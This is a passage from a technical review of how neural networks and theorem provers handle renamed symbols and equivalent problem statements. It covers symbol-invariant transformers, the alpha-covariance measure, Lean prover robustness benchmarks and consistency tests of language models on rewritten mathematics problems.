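The merging step is necessary because a single stream can't distinguish the other symbols from one another. The stream for $a$ would look the same if the formula were $(a\vee b)\wedge\neg b$. When Işık and Li removed the attention to the merged version, accuracy on the ten-symbol test fell from 95.05% to 72.35% in propositional logic, but only from 90.47% to 84.13% in temporal logic. The propositional formulas include operators such as "exactly one of $a$ and $b$", which make relations between symbols especially important.

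For $S$ symbols and a formula of length $L$, attention takes time proportional to $SL^2$ instead of $L^2$. This is practical with ten symbols, at about 5 milliseconds per propositional formula. On the temporal task, going from five to ten symbols doubled memory use from 1.9 to 3.9 gigabytes, while a standard transformer's memory use barely changed. A program or proof with hundreds of local variables would take too much time and memory.

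The network also can't introduce a symbol that is absent from the input, because that symbol has no stream. This rules out proofs that pick a fresh constant to stand for an arbitrary object. Işık and Li suggest keeping some spare streams for new symbols.

One can convert an existing transformer by reusing the vector for one symbol as "this" and the vector for another as "other", then training it further. Işık and Li did this without the merging step. After five passes through the training data, the converted network solved 90.55% of propositional formulas with up to five symbols, compared with 95.57% before conversion. The guarantee therefore came with lower accuracy on familiar formulas, though the converted network could also accept new symbols.

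### Alpha-covariance

To measure consistency, Işık and colleagues introduced alpha-covariance. Suppose the vocabulary has five symbols and a formula uses three of them. There are five choices for the first symbol, four for the second and three for the third, so the formula has

$$5\times4\times3=60$$

versions, including the original. These form its orbit under renaming. The model answers all 60, and a program undoes the renaming in each answer. If $U$ different answers remain, the score is

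$$1-\frac{U-1}{60-1}.$$

The score ranges from 1, for a model that always gives the same answer, to 0, for a model that never repeats an answer. Four different answers give a score of about 0.95, whether one occurs 57 times and the others once each, or each occurs 15 times. The score doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct.

### Results with biased and scarce data

The standard training sets contain about 800,000 random formulas with at most five symbols, so no name has a special role. Işık and colleagues created a biased version by renaming the symbols so that they always first appear in the answer in the same order. Every formula still has a correct answer, but a network can learn to always write the same symbol first. The test formulas did not have this bias.

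A second experiment used only a tenth of the original formulas. The table combines the results Işık and Li report for the earlier methods and the Symbol-Invariant Transformer.

| Training data | Method | Propositional: correct | Propositional: alpha-covariance | Temporal: correct | Temporal: alpha-covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.62% | 0.76 | 98.23% | 0.92 |
| Fixed naming order | Standard | 41.57% | 0.11 | 34.13% | 0.41 |
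| Fixed naming order | Random renaming | 93.85% | 0.93 | 97.96% | 0.99 |
| Fixed naming order | Partly random embeddings | 93.25% | 0.93 | 95.94% | 0.98 |
| Fixed naming order | Symbol-invariant | 98.03% | 1.00 | 98.24% | 1.00 |
| A tenth of the data | Standard | 63.26% | 0.53 | 87.47% | 0.86 |
| A tenth of the data | Random renaming | 57.48% | 0.95 | 89.50% | 0.98 |
| A tenth of the data | Partly random embeddings | 55.23% | 0.90 | 87.32% | 0.94 |
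| A tenth of the data | Symbol-invariant | 70.43% | 1.00 | 93.46% | 1.00 |

*Alpha-covariance is for formulas with five symbols.*

When variables in the training data were named in a fixed order, augmentation recovered nearly all the lost performance. This was an ideal case for augmentation, since random renaming removes exactly the bias that the researchers had introduced. The invariant network did even better, and on propositional logic it also beat the standard network trained on unbiased data. The networks differed somewhat in size, but Işık and Li report that enlarging the corresponding layers of a standard network did not improve it.

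With a tenth of the data, augmentation made the propositional network much more consistent but less accurate. The network may have had too few training steps to fit the more varied examples that augmentation produces. In the temporal experiment, a tenth of the data also meant about a tenth of the training steps, and the same may be true of the propositional one. The drop in accuracy can't come from wrong labels, because renaming preserves correctness exactly, or from unlikely inputs, because the formulas are random and no name is special. On temporal logic, though, augmentation raised accuracy by two percentage points, so the effect depends on the task.

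The researchers also trained networks on formulas with at most five symbols and tested them on formulas with up to ten. In the 2025 experiments, partly random embeddings did better than random renaming on both tasks, but somewhat worse than a standard network trained on formulas with up to ten symbols. The Symbol-Invariant Transformer did better than that standard network on the same propositional test.

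In 2026, the methods all scored about the same on temporal logic. Işık and Li had by then noticed that the training set contained only one formula with no symbols and relatively few with one symbol, and had added more of both. Before this change, the network trained with random renaming had failed on almost all formulas without symbols. Some of the earlier advantage of random embeddings may therefore have been unrelated to new names.

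### Correct answers that differ

Işık and Li also tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer versions. It solved 99.73% of the propositional formulas, more than any of the specialised networks, but its alpha-covariance fell from 0.43 with three symbols to 0.30 with four and 0.01 with five.

The researchers measured GPT-5.2's accuracy on 3,000 formulas with reasoning turned on. They measured its alpha-covariance on 100 formulas with reasoning turned off to save money. Some of its answers in the second test may have been wrong.

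A model that is always correct can still have an alpha-covariance of 0, because most formulas have several satisfying assignments. Suppose a model solves $a\vee b$ by making $a$ true. After $a$ and $b$ swap names, the formula is $b\vee a$, and the model again makes $a$ true. Undoing the swap turns the second answer into "make $b$ true". Both answers are correct, but they differ, so the alpha-covariance for this pair of formulas is 0.

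Formulas with more symbols can have more correct answers. Renaming the variables in $a\vee b\vee c\vee d\vee e$ using five names gives 120 versions. If answers can leave symbols out, each symbol can be true, false or absent, and any answer with at least one true symbol is correct. That gives $3^5-2^5=211$ correct answers, enough for each version to have a different one.

GPT-5.2's answers fit this explanation. Only 25.60% matched the answer in the dataset, so about 74% were correct alternatives. The specialised networks had learned from one solver's answers and matched them more often, which may have made their choices more uniform. Low alpha-covariance shows that names influence which answer a model chooses, but on tasks like these it doesn't show that names cause mistakes.

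Random sampling can also lower the score. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, had an alpha-covariance of 0.68 on temporal formulas with three symbols when every answer used the same random seed, and 0.42 when the seed varied.

### Symbols that never occur in training

A network can sometimes learn to handle new symbols without any special design. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) studies this with templates, which are strings with placeholders. In the simplest task, the template $\alpha\alpha$ is labelled $+1$ and $\alpha\beta$ is labelled $-1$. The network might be trained on AA, BB and AB, then tested on CC and CD.

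They prove that an ordinary fully connected network fails at this however much data it has. Neither CC nor CD shares a symbol with any training example, so the network has no basis for treating them differently. A transformer can compare the positions within a string. If we write 1 where two positions contain the same symbol and 0 where they don't, the two templates give

$$\alpha\alpha:\ \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad \alpha\beta:\ \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

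These tables are the same whatever the symbols are called. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a very wide one-layer transformer, in which only the last layer is trained, can use this information. With high probability, its error on a string with new symbols is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\delta$ sets the allowed probability of failure and $C$ is a constant that depends on the task. The quantity $\rho$ measures the diversity of the symbols. To find it, one takes the symbol that is most likely to fill a placeholder in any template, and divides 1 by that probability. If $m$ names are equally likely, each appears in a fraction $2/m$ of the $\alpha\beta$ examples, so $\rho=m/2$.

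With five names, $\rho$ is only 2.5, and more examples with the same names do not reduce the second term. More names do reduce it, but halving it takes four times as many. This supports random renaming with a large set of names, at least for tasks like these, where the answer is a number.

The result changes when the answer is itself a new symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that, early in training, a transformer learning to copy a single symbol makes no progress on symbols outside the training set if its embeddings have very many dimensions. Each training step adjusts the network along the directions of the training symbols' embeddings. A new symbol's random embedding is almost perpendicular to all of them, so the adjustments barely change how the network processes it.

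Adding one trainable number to each attention head fixes this by letting the head pass through a scaled copy of any vector. A second number per head helps attention find matching symbols, and it reduced the data needed for several template tasks about tenfold. Adding both numbers to each head in GPT-2, 288 parameters in total, slightly improved its predictions of Wikipedia text. Some attention heads in the published GPT-2 already contained a similar pattern, so ordinary training on text may teach part of this skill.

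Partly random embeddings avoid the copying problem in another way. Işık and colleagues' networks copied strings perfectly even when the strings had more distinct symbols than any in training. Because the program keeps drawing new vectors, the network is trained on far more of them than there are names in the data. In the best network for temporal logic, the random part had five coordinates, each either 1 or −1 before scaling. That allows only 32 different vectors, and all of them would have come up many times in training, so even a symbol absent from the data would get a random part the network had already been trained on.

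*Lexinvariant Language Models* (Huang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) had already applied random embeddings to every token, including ordinary letters and punctuation. The model assigns each token a new random vector in each text, so it has to infer what each symbol means from repetition. It gives "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability because they are relabellings of each other. Huang and colleagues describe this as a very aggressive form of data augmentation.

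They prove that the average error in such a model's predicted probabilities can fall below $\epsilon$ once the text is about $d/\epsilon^4$ tokens long, where $d$ is the vocabulary size, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error can therefore take 16 times as much text. After 511 characters, their model had a perplexity of 3.38, compared with 2.00 for a standard model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely characters the model is choosing between. The gap closed much more slowly with a vocabulary of 32,000 words and word fragments, because few of them occur more than once in a short text.

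The model did better than the standard one on tasks where symbols have no fixed meaning. It was right 91.8% of the time when looking up a symbol in a list of pairs given in the text, compared with 48.5% for the standard model. But ordinary words do have fixed meanings, and Huang and colleagues consider full invariance far too strong for most practical uses. They also tried randomising only a fifth of the tokens in each text, which was 25% more likely to improve performance than to harm it on a broad collection of language tasks.

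Işık and colleagues keep fixed embeddings for operators and randomise only the symbols that are interchangeable. Someone has to specify which symbols those are, which is harder in code than in logic. They give the example of two variables named for an electricity bill and a water bill, which a program may treat identically even though the names mean different things to a reader.

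## Equivalent statements in Lean theorem proving

Formal theorem proving is a cleaner test of invariance than most, because software can check both whether a proof is correct and whether two problems are equivalent. Much of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to verify. This is a small theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem larger_pos (x y : ℝ) (h₁ : x > 0) (h₂ : y > x) : y > 0 := by
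  linarith
```

The first line introduces two real numbers, assumes that $x>0$ and $y>x$, and sets the goal of proving $y>0$. Lean converts this into a state, which lists the assumptions and the remaining goals. A tactic is a command that changes the state, and a proof is a sequence of tactics that leaves no goals. Here the proof needs only the tactic `linarith`, which combines linear inequalities. If a tactic fails or a goal remains, Lean rejects the proof.

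A language model can act as a prover by writing the whole sequence of tactics. Developers usually allow it many attempts and report pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of $k$ attempts.

Listing the assumptions in a different order, or writing $0<x$ for $x>0$, does not change the theorem. An invariant prover would be equally likely to prove each version.

### Certifying equivalence

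One way to certify that two statements are equivalent is to prove each while assuming the other. *SemantEq* (2026) does this with two Lean files, one for each direction. But if both statements are true, a prover can ignore the assumption and prove the goal from scratch, so two unrelated theorems could pass the check.

Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, use a stricter test. To show that a proof of the variant yields a proof of the original, they derive each of the variant's assumptions from the original's assumptions, then derive the original goal from the variant's goal. They then do the same in the other direction. In one of their problems, the goal is to prove that there are two positive whole numbers $x$ for which $x^2+4x+4<20$. A variant writes the assumption as $(x+2)^2<20$, and expanding the square shows that each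 assumption follows from the other.

Such certificates can also correct mistaken labels. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) describes two topology statements that an existing dataset had labelled inequivalent. One used the closure of a set and the other used cluster points, but a theorem already in Lean's library proves that these are equivalent.

In Lean, as in logic generally, a proof of one statement may fail for an equivalent one. Olejniczak and colleagues give an example in which replacing $n+1$ with $1+n$ in the statement makes Lean reject the proof.

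### Inequalities built from simpler ones

Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, tested provers on 75 fairly easy olympiad-style inequalities, called seeds, and two variants of each. Suppose the seed is $x+\tfrac1x\geq 2$ for positive $x$. Its variants could be

$$\Big(x+\frac1x\Big)\Big(y+\frac1y\Big)\geq 4\qquad\text{and}\qquad x^2+\frac{1}{x^2}\geq 2.$$

The first duplicates the seed with new variables and multiplies the two copies, or adds them if the right-hand side might be negative. The second replaces each variable with an expression, here its square. Both are easy for a person who has already proved the seed.

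| Prover | Seeds | Duplicated | Substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.0% | 58.6% | 52.5% |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 59.4% | 11.7% | 45.2% |
| STP | 59.1% | 14.3% | 23.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 48.6% | 0.4% | 14.0% |

*Problems solved within 32 attempts, for the 25 seeds based on the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM) and their variants.*

These variants are not strictly equivalent to their seeds, so the drops in score do not measure invariance alone. Proving a duplicated problem requires the seed's argument twice, plus a step to combine the results. If a prover gets that argument right half the time, and the two uses are independent, it will get both right only a quarter of the time. The substituted problems require the argument only once, so their lower scores are better evidence that the form of a problem matters.

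The provers' methods explain part of the difficulty. Most relied on `nlinarith`, a tactic that searches for a proof by multiplying known inequalities together, and gave it facts such as "squares are never negative". Duplicating a problem doubles the number of variables, which probably makes this brute-force search much harder. Some models named the right classical inequality in their comments but did not use it in the proof.

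Zhao and colleagues also gave models the seed's complete Lean proof along with the variant. They emphasise that performance stayed poor, but the proof helped in most cases. With 128 attempts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a general reasoning model, improved on five of the six groups of variants. Its score on duplicated problems based on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality rose from 33% to 84%. The exception was the duplicated AM-GM problems, where its score fell from 19% to 16%.

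Finally, they tried augmentation, generating 15,000 transformed problems from the 25 AM-GM seeds. They had a language model write proofs and kept about 8,000 that Lean accepted. Fine-tuning Goedel-Prover-SFT on these raised its score on duplicated AM-GM problems from 4% to 56% with 3,200 attempts. The prover barely improved on variants of the other 50 seeds, so its ability to handle transformations of familiar problems did not carry over to new ones.

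### EvolProver's rewrites and new problems

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EvolProver*, used a broader mixture of training data. Part of it came from exact rewrites. Their program parses a Lean statement into a syntax tree, which shows how its parts fit together, and moves through the tree applying rules at random. There are seven rules:

- change the order of the assumptions
- swap the operands of a commutative operation, as in $xy$ and $yx$
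- regroup terms, as in $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$
- apply the distributive law, as in $a(b+c)$ and $ab+ac$
- apply De Morgan's laws, as in $\neg(p\wedge q)$ and $\neg p\vee\neg q$
- swap the two sides of a symmetric relation such as equality
- replace a relation with its mirror image, as in $x>y$ and $y<x$

One example theorem assumes $xy=4$, $x>y$ and $x^3-y^3=3555$, in that order. The rewritten theorem starts with $y<x$ and $3555=x^3-y^3$, and puts the assumption about the product last. Rules like these have side conditions, such as keeping an assumption after any others it depends on.

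The other part consisted of new problems written by language models. Some were harder or easier versions of existing theorems, and others moved a theorem to a different area of mathematics. Tian and colleagues call the second kind a "semantic symmetry", but the symmetry is loose. One original theorem states that if $m$ and $n$ are integers with $2m+n=0$, then $m^3\neq n^3-15$. The geometric version states that if points $P$, $Q$ and $R$ satisfy $2\overrightarrow{PQ}+\overrightarrow{QR}=\vec{0}$, then the squared distance $PQ^2$ is not $PR^2-15$. This is true for a much simpler reason, that the two distances are equal, and proving one theorem does not prove the other.

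The researchers selected 70,000 theorems from public collections and used language models to produce 57,400 new statements that passed their checks. The exact rewrites expanded these to about 96,700. Two existing provers then attempted each statement 50 times. Removing failures and duplicates left 39,200 statements with verified proofs.

Checking the proofs removes a risk that augmentation has in other fields. A faulty image transformation can put a wrong label in the training set without anyone noticing. In Lean, if a faulty rewrite makes a theorem false, it has no correct proof, so it is left out of the training set. If the rewrite produces a different but true theorem, the new statement and its proof are still a correct training example.

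Training had two stages. The first fine-tuned DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the new data mixed with public data. The second used reinforcement learning on 2,718 problems that the model already solved in some, but fewer than half, of its attempts. The reward was 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise.

| Training data | Reinforcement learning | Ineq-Comp seeds | Ineq-Comp variants | MiniF2F test |
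|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | Yes | 43.26% | 14.89% | 52.05% |
| Public data and new problems | No | 49.79% | 29.19% | 65.16% |
| Public data, new problems and rewrites | No | 49.82% | 30.35% | 66.39% |
| Public data and new problems | Yes | 50.36% | 33.05% | 68.22% |
| Public data, new problems and rewrites | Yes | 52.20% | 34.02% | 69.80% |

*Problems solved within 32 attempts. MiniF2F is a collection of 488 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, and half of them form the test set.*

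The complete method more than doubled the score on Ineq-Comp's variants, from 14.89% to 34.02%. But the model without exact rewrites reached 33.05%, so the rewrites added only about one percentage point, or between one and two problems out of 150. On MiniF2F they added 1.6 points. Tian and colleagues measure robustness as the score on variants divided by the score on seeds. Adding the rewrites lowered this ratio slightly, from 65.62% to 65.17%, because the score on seeds rose proportionally more.

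Even the larger improvement may come partly from imitating a stronger prover rather than from variety in the problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which has almost 100 times as many parameters as EvolProver, wrote some of the new proofs, and the model trained only on public data was not trained on them.

The ablation also does not show how much exact rewrites can achieve on their own, because no model was trained with the rewrites alone. Training on the new problems may already have produced some of the same robustness, leaving less for the rewrites to add. Tian and colleagues call a rewrites-only experiment infeasible because their program applies the rewrites to the output of the other two methods, but the rules should work on public theorems too.

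### Tactics that cannot be undone

Tactics do not form a group. Some steps in a proof, such as swapping the sides of an equation, are reversible, but many are not. Suppose we assume $x>1$ and want to prove $x+1>1$. A tactic can replace the assumption with the weaker $x>0$, which is still enough, but no tactic can then recover $x>1$ from $x>0$. Many tactics also work only on certain states, whereas a rotation can be applied to any square image.

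Olejniczak and colleagues instead use a category, which consists of objects and arrows between them. Arrows can be followed one after another, and each object has an arrow that does nothing, but an arrow need not have a reverse. A group is the special case with a single object and only reversible arrows.

In a rewriting category, the objects are Lean statements. An arrow from $T$ to $T'$ is a sequence of tactics that turns the initial state of $T$ into that of $T'$. Putting these tactics before any proof of $T'$ gives a proof of $T$. Two statements are equivalent if there are arrows in both directions. Researchers can narrow this notion of equivalence by allowing fewer tactics.

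This framework leads to two possible requirements for a prover. The first, proof equivariance, concerns the proofs themselves. Let $t$ be an arrow from $T$ to $T'$. Then the prover should continue a proof of $T$ that starts with $t$ exactly as it would prove $T'$:

$$p(u\mid T')=\frac{p(t\text{ followed by }u\mid T)}{p(\text{starts with }t\mid T)}.$$

For example, if 40% of the prover's attempts at $T$ start with $t$, and 10% consist of $t$ followed by $u$, then 25% of its attempts at $T'$ should be $u$. A prover that chooses one tactic at a time, based only on the current state, has this property automatically, because its choices at $T'$ are the same whether it started there or got there by applying $t$. It can lose the property when it searches many branches with a limited budget. A model that writes a whole proof from the text of the theorem isn't guaranteed to have the property.

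The second requirement, success invariance, is weaker. If $s(T)$ is the probability that one attempt at $T$ succeeds, then

$$s(T)=s(T')\quad\text{whenever } T \text{ and } T' \text{ are equivalent.}$$

The proofs of equivalent statements can differ as long as proof attempts succeed equally often for each statement. This standard is still demanding, because one statement can take more work to prove than an equivalent one.

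### Dividing attempts among versions

A user can make an existing prover less sensitive to wording by giving it several equivalent versions of a theorem. Olejniczak and colleagues call this a rewriting ensemble. It resembles averaging predictions over transformed images, but no averaging is needed because one accepted proof is enough.

Suppose a theorem has two equivalent versions, and each attempt succeeds 80% of the time on one and 20% on the other. We have two attempts and don't know which version is easier. If we pick a version at random and use both attempts on it, the chance of success is 96% or 36%, for an average of 66%. If we try each version once, the chance that both attempts fail is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$, so the chance of success is 84%.

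In general, if an attempt fails with probability $q_1$ on one version and $q_2$ on the other, splitting the attempts lowers the average probability of failure by

$$\frac{q_1^2+q_2^2}{2}-q_1q_2=\frac{(q_1-q_2)^2}{2}.$$

This can't be negative, and it grows as the versions become more unequal.

Olejniczak and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of versions. With a fixed number of attempts, spreading them evenly over more versions never lowers the expected chance of success. The proof assumes that each version's success probability is an independent draw from the same distribution, so nothing indicates in advance which version is easier. If we knew which version was easier in the example, we should use both attempts on it and succeed 96% of the time. For a well-known problem, the original wording may be predictably easier than the other versions.

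They also prove that the ensemble becomes success-invariant as the numbers of versions and of attempts per version grow without limit. In that limit, the ensemble is certain to solve a theorem if the prover has any chance on any version the ensemble can generate. This is a weak guarantee, because unlimited attempts at the original would also be certain to succeed if the prover had any chance on it. In practice, performance with a few dozen attempts matters more.

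### Original and rewritten competition problems

To measure success invariance, Olejniczak and colleagues built miniF2F-rw from the 488 problems in MiniF2F. GPT-5.4 wrote 5 to 15 versions of each problem and renamed the variables in some of them. The researchers removed versions that made a problem much simpler or needlessly complicated, such as those that replaced 1 with $0!$. They then certified equivalence in both directions, using standard tactics first and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 when those failed. This left 5,726 statements.

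| Prover | Validation: original | Validation: rewritten | Test: original | Test: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7% | 51.6% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6% | 53.9% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4% | 71.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% |

*Problems solved within eight attempts. The rewritten scores are averages over randomly chosen versions.*

All three provers did worse on the rewritten problems, and the drop was larger on the validation half of the collection. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 dropped 7.3 points on the validation half and 2.0 on the test half. Developers use validation problems to choose between versions of a model, and some train on them, as Tian and colleagues did. The larger drop suggests that part of the provers' success came from familiarity with the original wording. The drop on the test half is a better estimate of how much wording affects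 provers on less familiar problems, though they may have seen some of those too.

The next experiment compared ways of using 64 attempts on the test problems:

| Prover | All on the original | All on one random version | Split over eight certified versions | Split over the original and seven new versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.8% | 55.2% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 59.0% | 56.4% | 59.9% | 57.1% |
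| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.8% | 67.6% |

Splitting the proof attempts among equivalent versions of a statement always beat using a single random version, as the theory predicts, but did not always beat using the original, which tended to be one of the easier versions.

The last column uses versions generated when the prover receives the problem. The program searches Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, for equations and equivalences that hold without extra conditions, and uses them to rewrite parts of the statement. It also tries some standard simplification tactics. It then keeps the seven versions to which the prover's language model assigns the highest probability, on the theory that familiar-looking statements are easier. If the prover solves one of them, the program puts the rewriting steps in front of the proof to get a proof of the original.

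This method helped most on Ineq-Comp's variants, where it raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score from 37.3% to 45.5% with 64 attempts. On the seeds, the score fell from 66.7% to 64.7%. This would make sense if the seeds were already in a form that suited the prover and many variants were not. Goedel-Prover-DPO gained less on the variants, rising from 15.3% to 17.0%. On ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems, the method barely changed DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score.

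With 32 attempts, the ensemble solved 40.8% of Ineq-Comp's variants and EvolProver solved 34.0%. But DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 34.8% without the ensemble, so this comparison does not show that rewriting at test time works better than training on rewritten theorems.

### Reasoning provers and newer models

These experiments mainly used provers that write a proof immediately. Reasoning provers first work through the problem at length and write about ten times as much text per attempt. Olejniczak and colleagues tested three reasoning provers on a smaller scale, with up to 32 attempts instead of 64.

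| Reasoning prover | One attempt: original | One attempt: rewritten | 32 attempts: original | 32 attempts: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 58.9% | 56.0% | 77.5% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B with reasoning | 58.0% | 53.4% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 55.0% | 52.2% | 71.3% | 70.7% |

*Test half of miniF2F-rw.*

The reasoning provers still did better on the original wording, but with 32 attempts the difference was two points or less. An ensemble raised Kimina-Prover's score from 71.3% to 74.4% but changed the other two provers' scores very little.

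There is little evidence on newer models. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, had experts reformulate 30 university-level problems. Goedel-Prover-V2, the most successful prover on their full benchmark, solved six problems only in their original form and none only in their reformulated form. If the two versions were equally hard, a 6–0 split in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. The split was only 2–1 for GPT-5.4 and 3–1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

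Eleven of the 14 systems did better on the original problems, but all of them attempted the same 30 problems, so a few hard reformulations could explain much of this difference. The reformulations can also require extra work. One original problem is to prove that the weighted averages of three points fill a certain triangle. The reformulated problem is to prove that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points, so the prover also has to work with the definition of a convex set.

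*IneqAgent* (2026) compares several newer systems on inequalities, including the 50 competition and exam problems that come with Ineq-Comp. It leaves out Ineq-Comp's seeds and their variants, so its results do not show whether the systems do equally well when the same inequality takes a different form.

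## How consistent language models are across equivalent problems

A language model's average accuracy can stay almost the same when someone rewrites every problem in a test, even if the model now solves different problems. Hong and colleagues found this when they renamed the variables in problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. The accuracy of LLaDA-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, rose from 28.5% to 30.2%. Of all the problems, 8.1% went from solved to failed after the renaming, and 9.8% went from failed to solved. LLaDA-8B therefore failed more than a quarter of the problems it had originally solved, but its average accuracy didn't show this because the gains on other problems offset the loss.

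### Any-view and all-view correctness

Any-view correctness is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of the tested versions. All-view correctness is the share that it solves in every version. If there are two versions, and the change between them breaks a fraction $b$ of all problems and repairs a fraction $r$, then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=r-b,\qquad\qquad \text{any-view}-\text{all-view}=r+b.$$

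Of 235 problems, LLaDA-8B solved 20.4% under both sets of names (all-view correctness). Renaming broke 19 problems that the model had solved and repaired 23 that it had missed. Including these gives an any-view correctness of 38.3%. The gap of 17.9 points is about ten times the change in accuracy. The net gain of four problems could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that renaming helped.

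These measures count only whether an answer is correct, so a model does not score lower for giving different correct answers, as GPT-5.2 did under alpha-covariance. Adding a version of a problem can only lower all-view correctness and can only raise any-view correctness, so a score based on eight versions is not comparable with one based on two.

### Telling wording from chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving any version of any problem. If it attempts eight versions of each problem once, its any-view correctness (the share of problems where it solves at least one version) will be about 99.6% and its all-view correctness (the share where it solves all eight) about 0.4%, even though the wording makes no difference.

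Repeated attempts can separate the two effects. Let $p_g$ be the probability that the model solves version $g$ of a problem, and $\bar p$ the average over all $m$ versions. If we pick a version at random and let the model attempt it once, the variance of the result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac1m\sum_g p_g(1-p_g)+\frac1m\sum_g(p_g-\bar p)^2.$$

The first sum measures random variation between attempts at the same version, and the second measures the effect of the wording. If a model solves one version 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, its average accuracy is 50%, and the total of 0.25 splits into 0.09 from chance and 0.16 from wording. If it solves both half the time, its average accuracy is still 50%, but all 0.25 comes from chance.

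In their main experiments, Hong and colleagues had the model always choose its most probable output, so any change in correctness must come from the change in the input. But this does not show that one wording is harder than another, since almost any edit might change the answer to a borderline problem. They therefore ran a second experiment with random sampling. For a problem with $m$ versions, they compared $m$ attempts at the original with one attempt at each version. If wording made no difference, both procedures would have the same expected score.

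| Task and model | Versions | Same input repeated: all / any | Different versions: all / any | Increase in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 16 cells, LLaDA-8B | 8 | 36.2% / 52.0% | 1.3% / 98.6% | 81.5 points |
| Sudoku, 32 cells, Dream-7B | 8 | 55.1% / 74.4% | 17.4% / 99.9% | 63.2 points |
| Code completion, LLaDA-8B | 2 | 37.3% / 53.6% | 28.5% / 57.6% | 12.8 points |
| MATH-500, LLaDA-8B | 2 | 16.8% / 29.4% | 16.2% / 33.7% | 5.0 points |
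| MATH-500, Dream-7B | 2 | 14.3% / 17.5% | 9.1% / 19.2% | 6.8 points |

*In the Sudoku task, the model fills in cells whose values follow from the visible digits. The versions are the eight rotations and reflections of the board.*

Whether LLaDA-8B solved a Sudoku board depended heavily on the board's orientation, and success in one orientation was roughly independent of success in another. In eight attempts at each board in the same orientation, the model solved about half of the boards at least once, and it usually solved those every time. When it saw each board in eight different orientations, it solved nearly every board at least once but almost none every time.

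The effect on mathematics was much smaller. LLaDA-8B's gap between any-view and all-view correctness was 17.5 points with different versions and 12.6 points when the wording stayed the same, so most of the inconsistency in this experiment was random variation. For two other models, the gap increased by only three or four points, which could have been due to chance.

LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B are diffusion language models, which start with the answer hidden and fill in its positions in a flexible order. Ordinary models, which write from left to right, are inconsistent too. Hong and colleagues tested two small left-to-right models on 328 mathematics problems with two to four versions each, always taking the most probable output. Qwen2.5-7B solved 47.0% of the problems in at least one version and 29.9% in all of them, while Llama-3.1-8B solved 43.9% and 22.6%. On 500 Sudoku boards with only four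 cells to fill in, Qwen2.5-7B solved every board in at least one of eight orientations but only 1.6% of the boards in all eight. About a sixth of its outputs were unreadable, which explains some of the failures, but at least 148 boards received both correct and wrong answers that were readable.

### Renamed and rewritten Putnam problems

Most frontier models are too large or too restricted for such detailed experiments, but researchers can still compare the models' answers to renamed problems with their answers to the originals. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, built the PutnamGAP benchmark from 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. They made five variants of each problem and tested 18 models.

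One problem asks for the best proportions of a buoy made of a cylinder and two cones. Its surface area is fixed and its volume is $V=\tfrac53\pi r^2h$. Four of the variants only rename the variables:

- descriptive names, such as "radius" for $r$
- unrelated words, such as "monument" for $r$
- misleading terms, such as "surfacearea" for the volume $V$
- garbled strings, such as "qzxwvtnp" for $r$

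The fifth variant gives the buoy one cone instead of two and changes which surfaces count. The best ratio of $h$ to $r$ changes from about 0.89 to about 1.55, but the solution has the same steps: write down the area and volume, eliminate one variable, differentiate, check the endpoints and find the ratio.

| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Garbled | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
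| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 59.0% | 56.6% | 55.9% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 52.8% | 47.6% | 49.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 23.0% | 22.2% | 21.7% | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 3.0% |

*Accuracy of five of the 18 models on PutnamGAP.*

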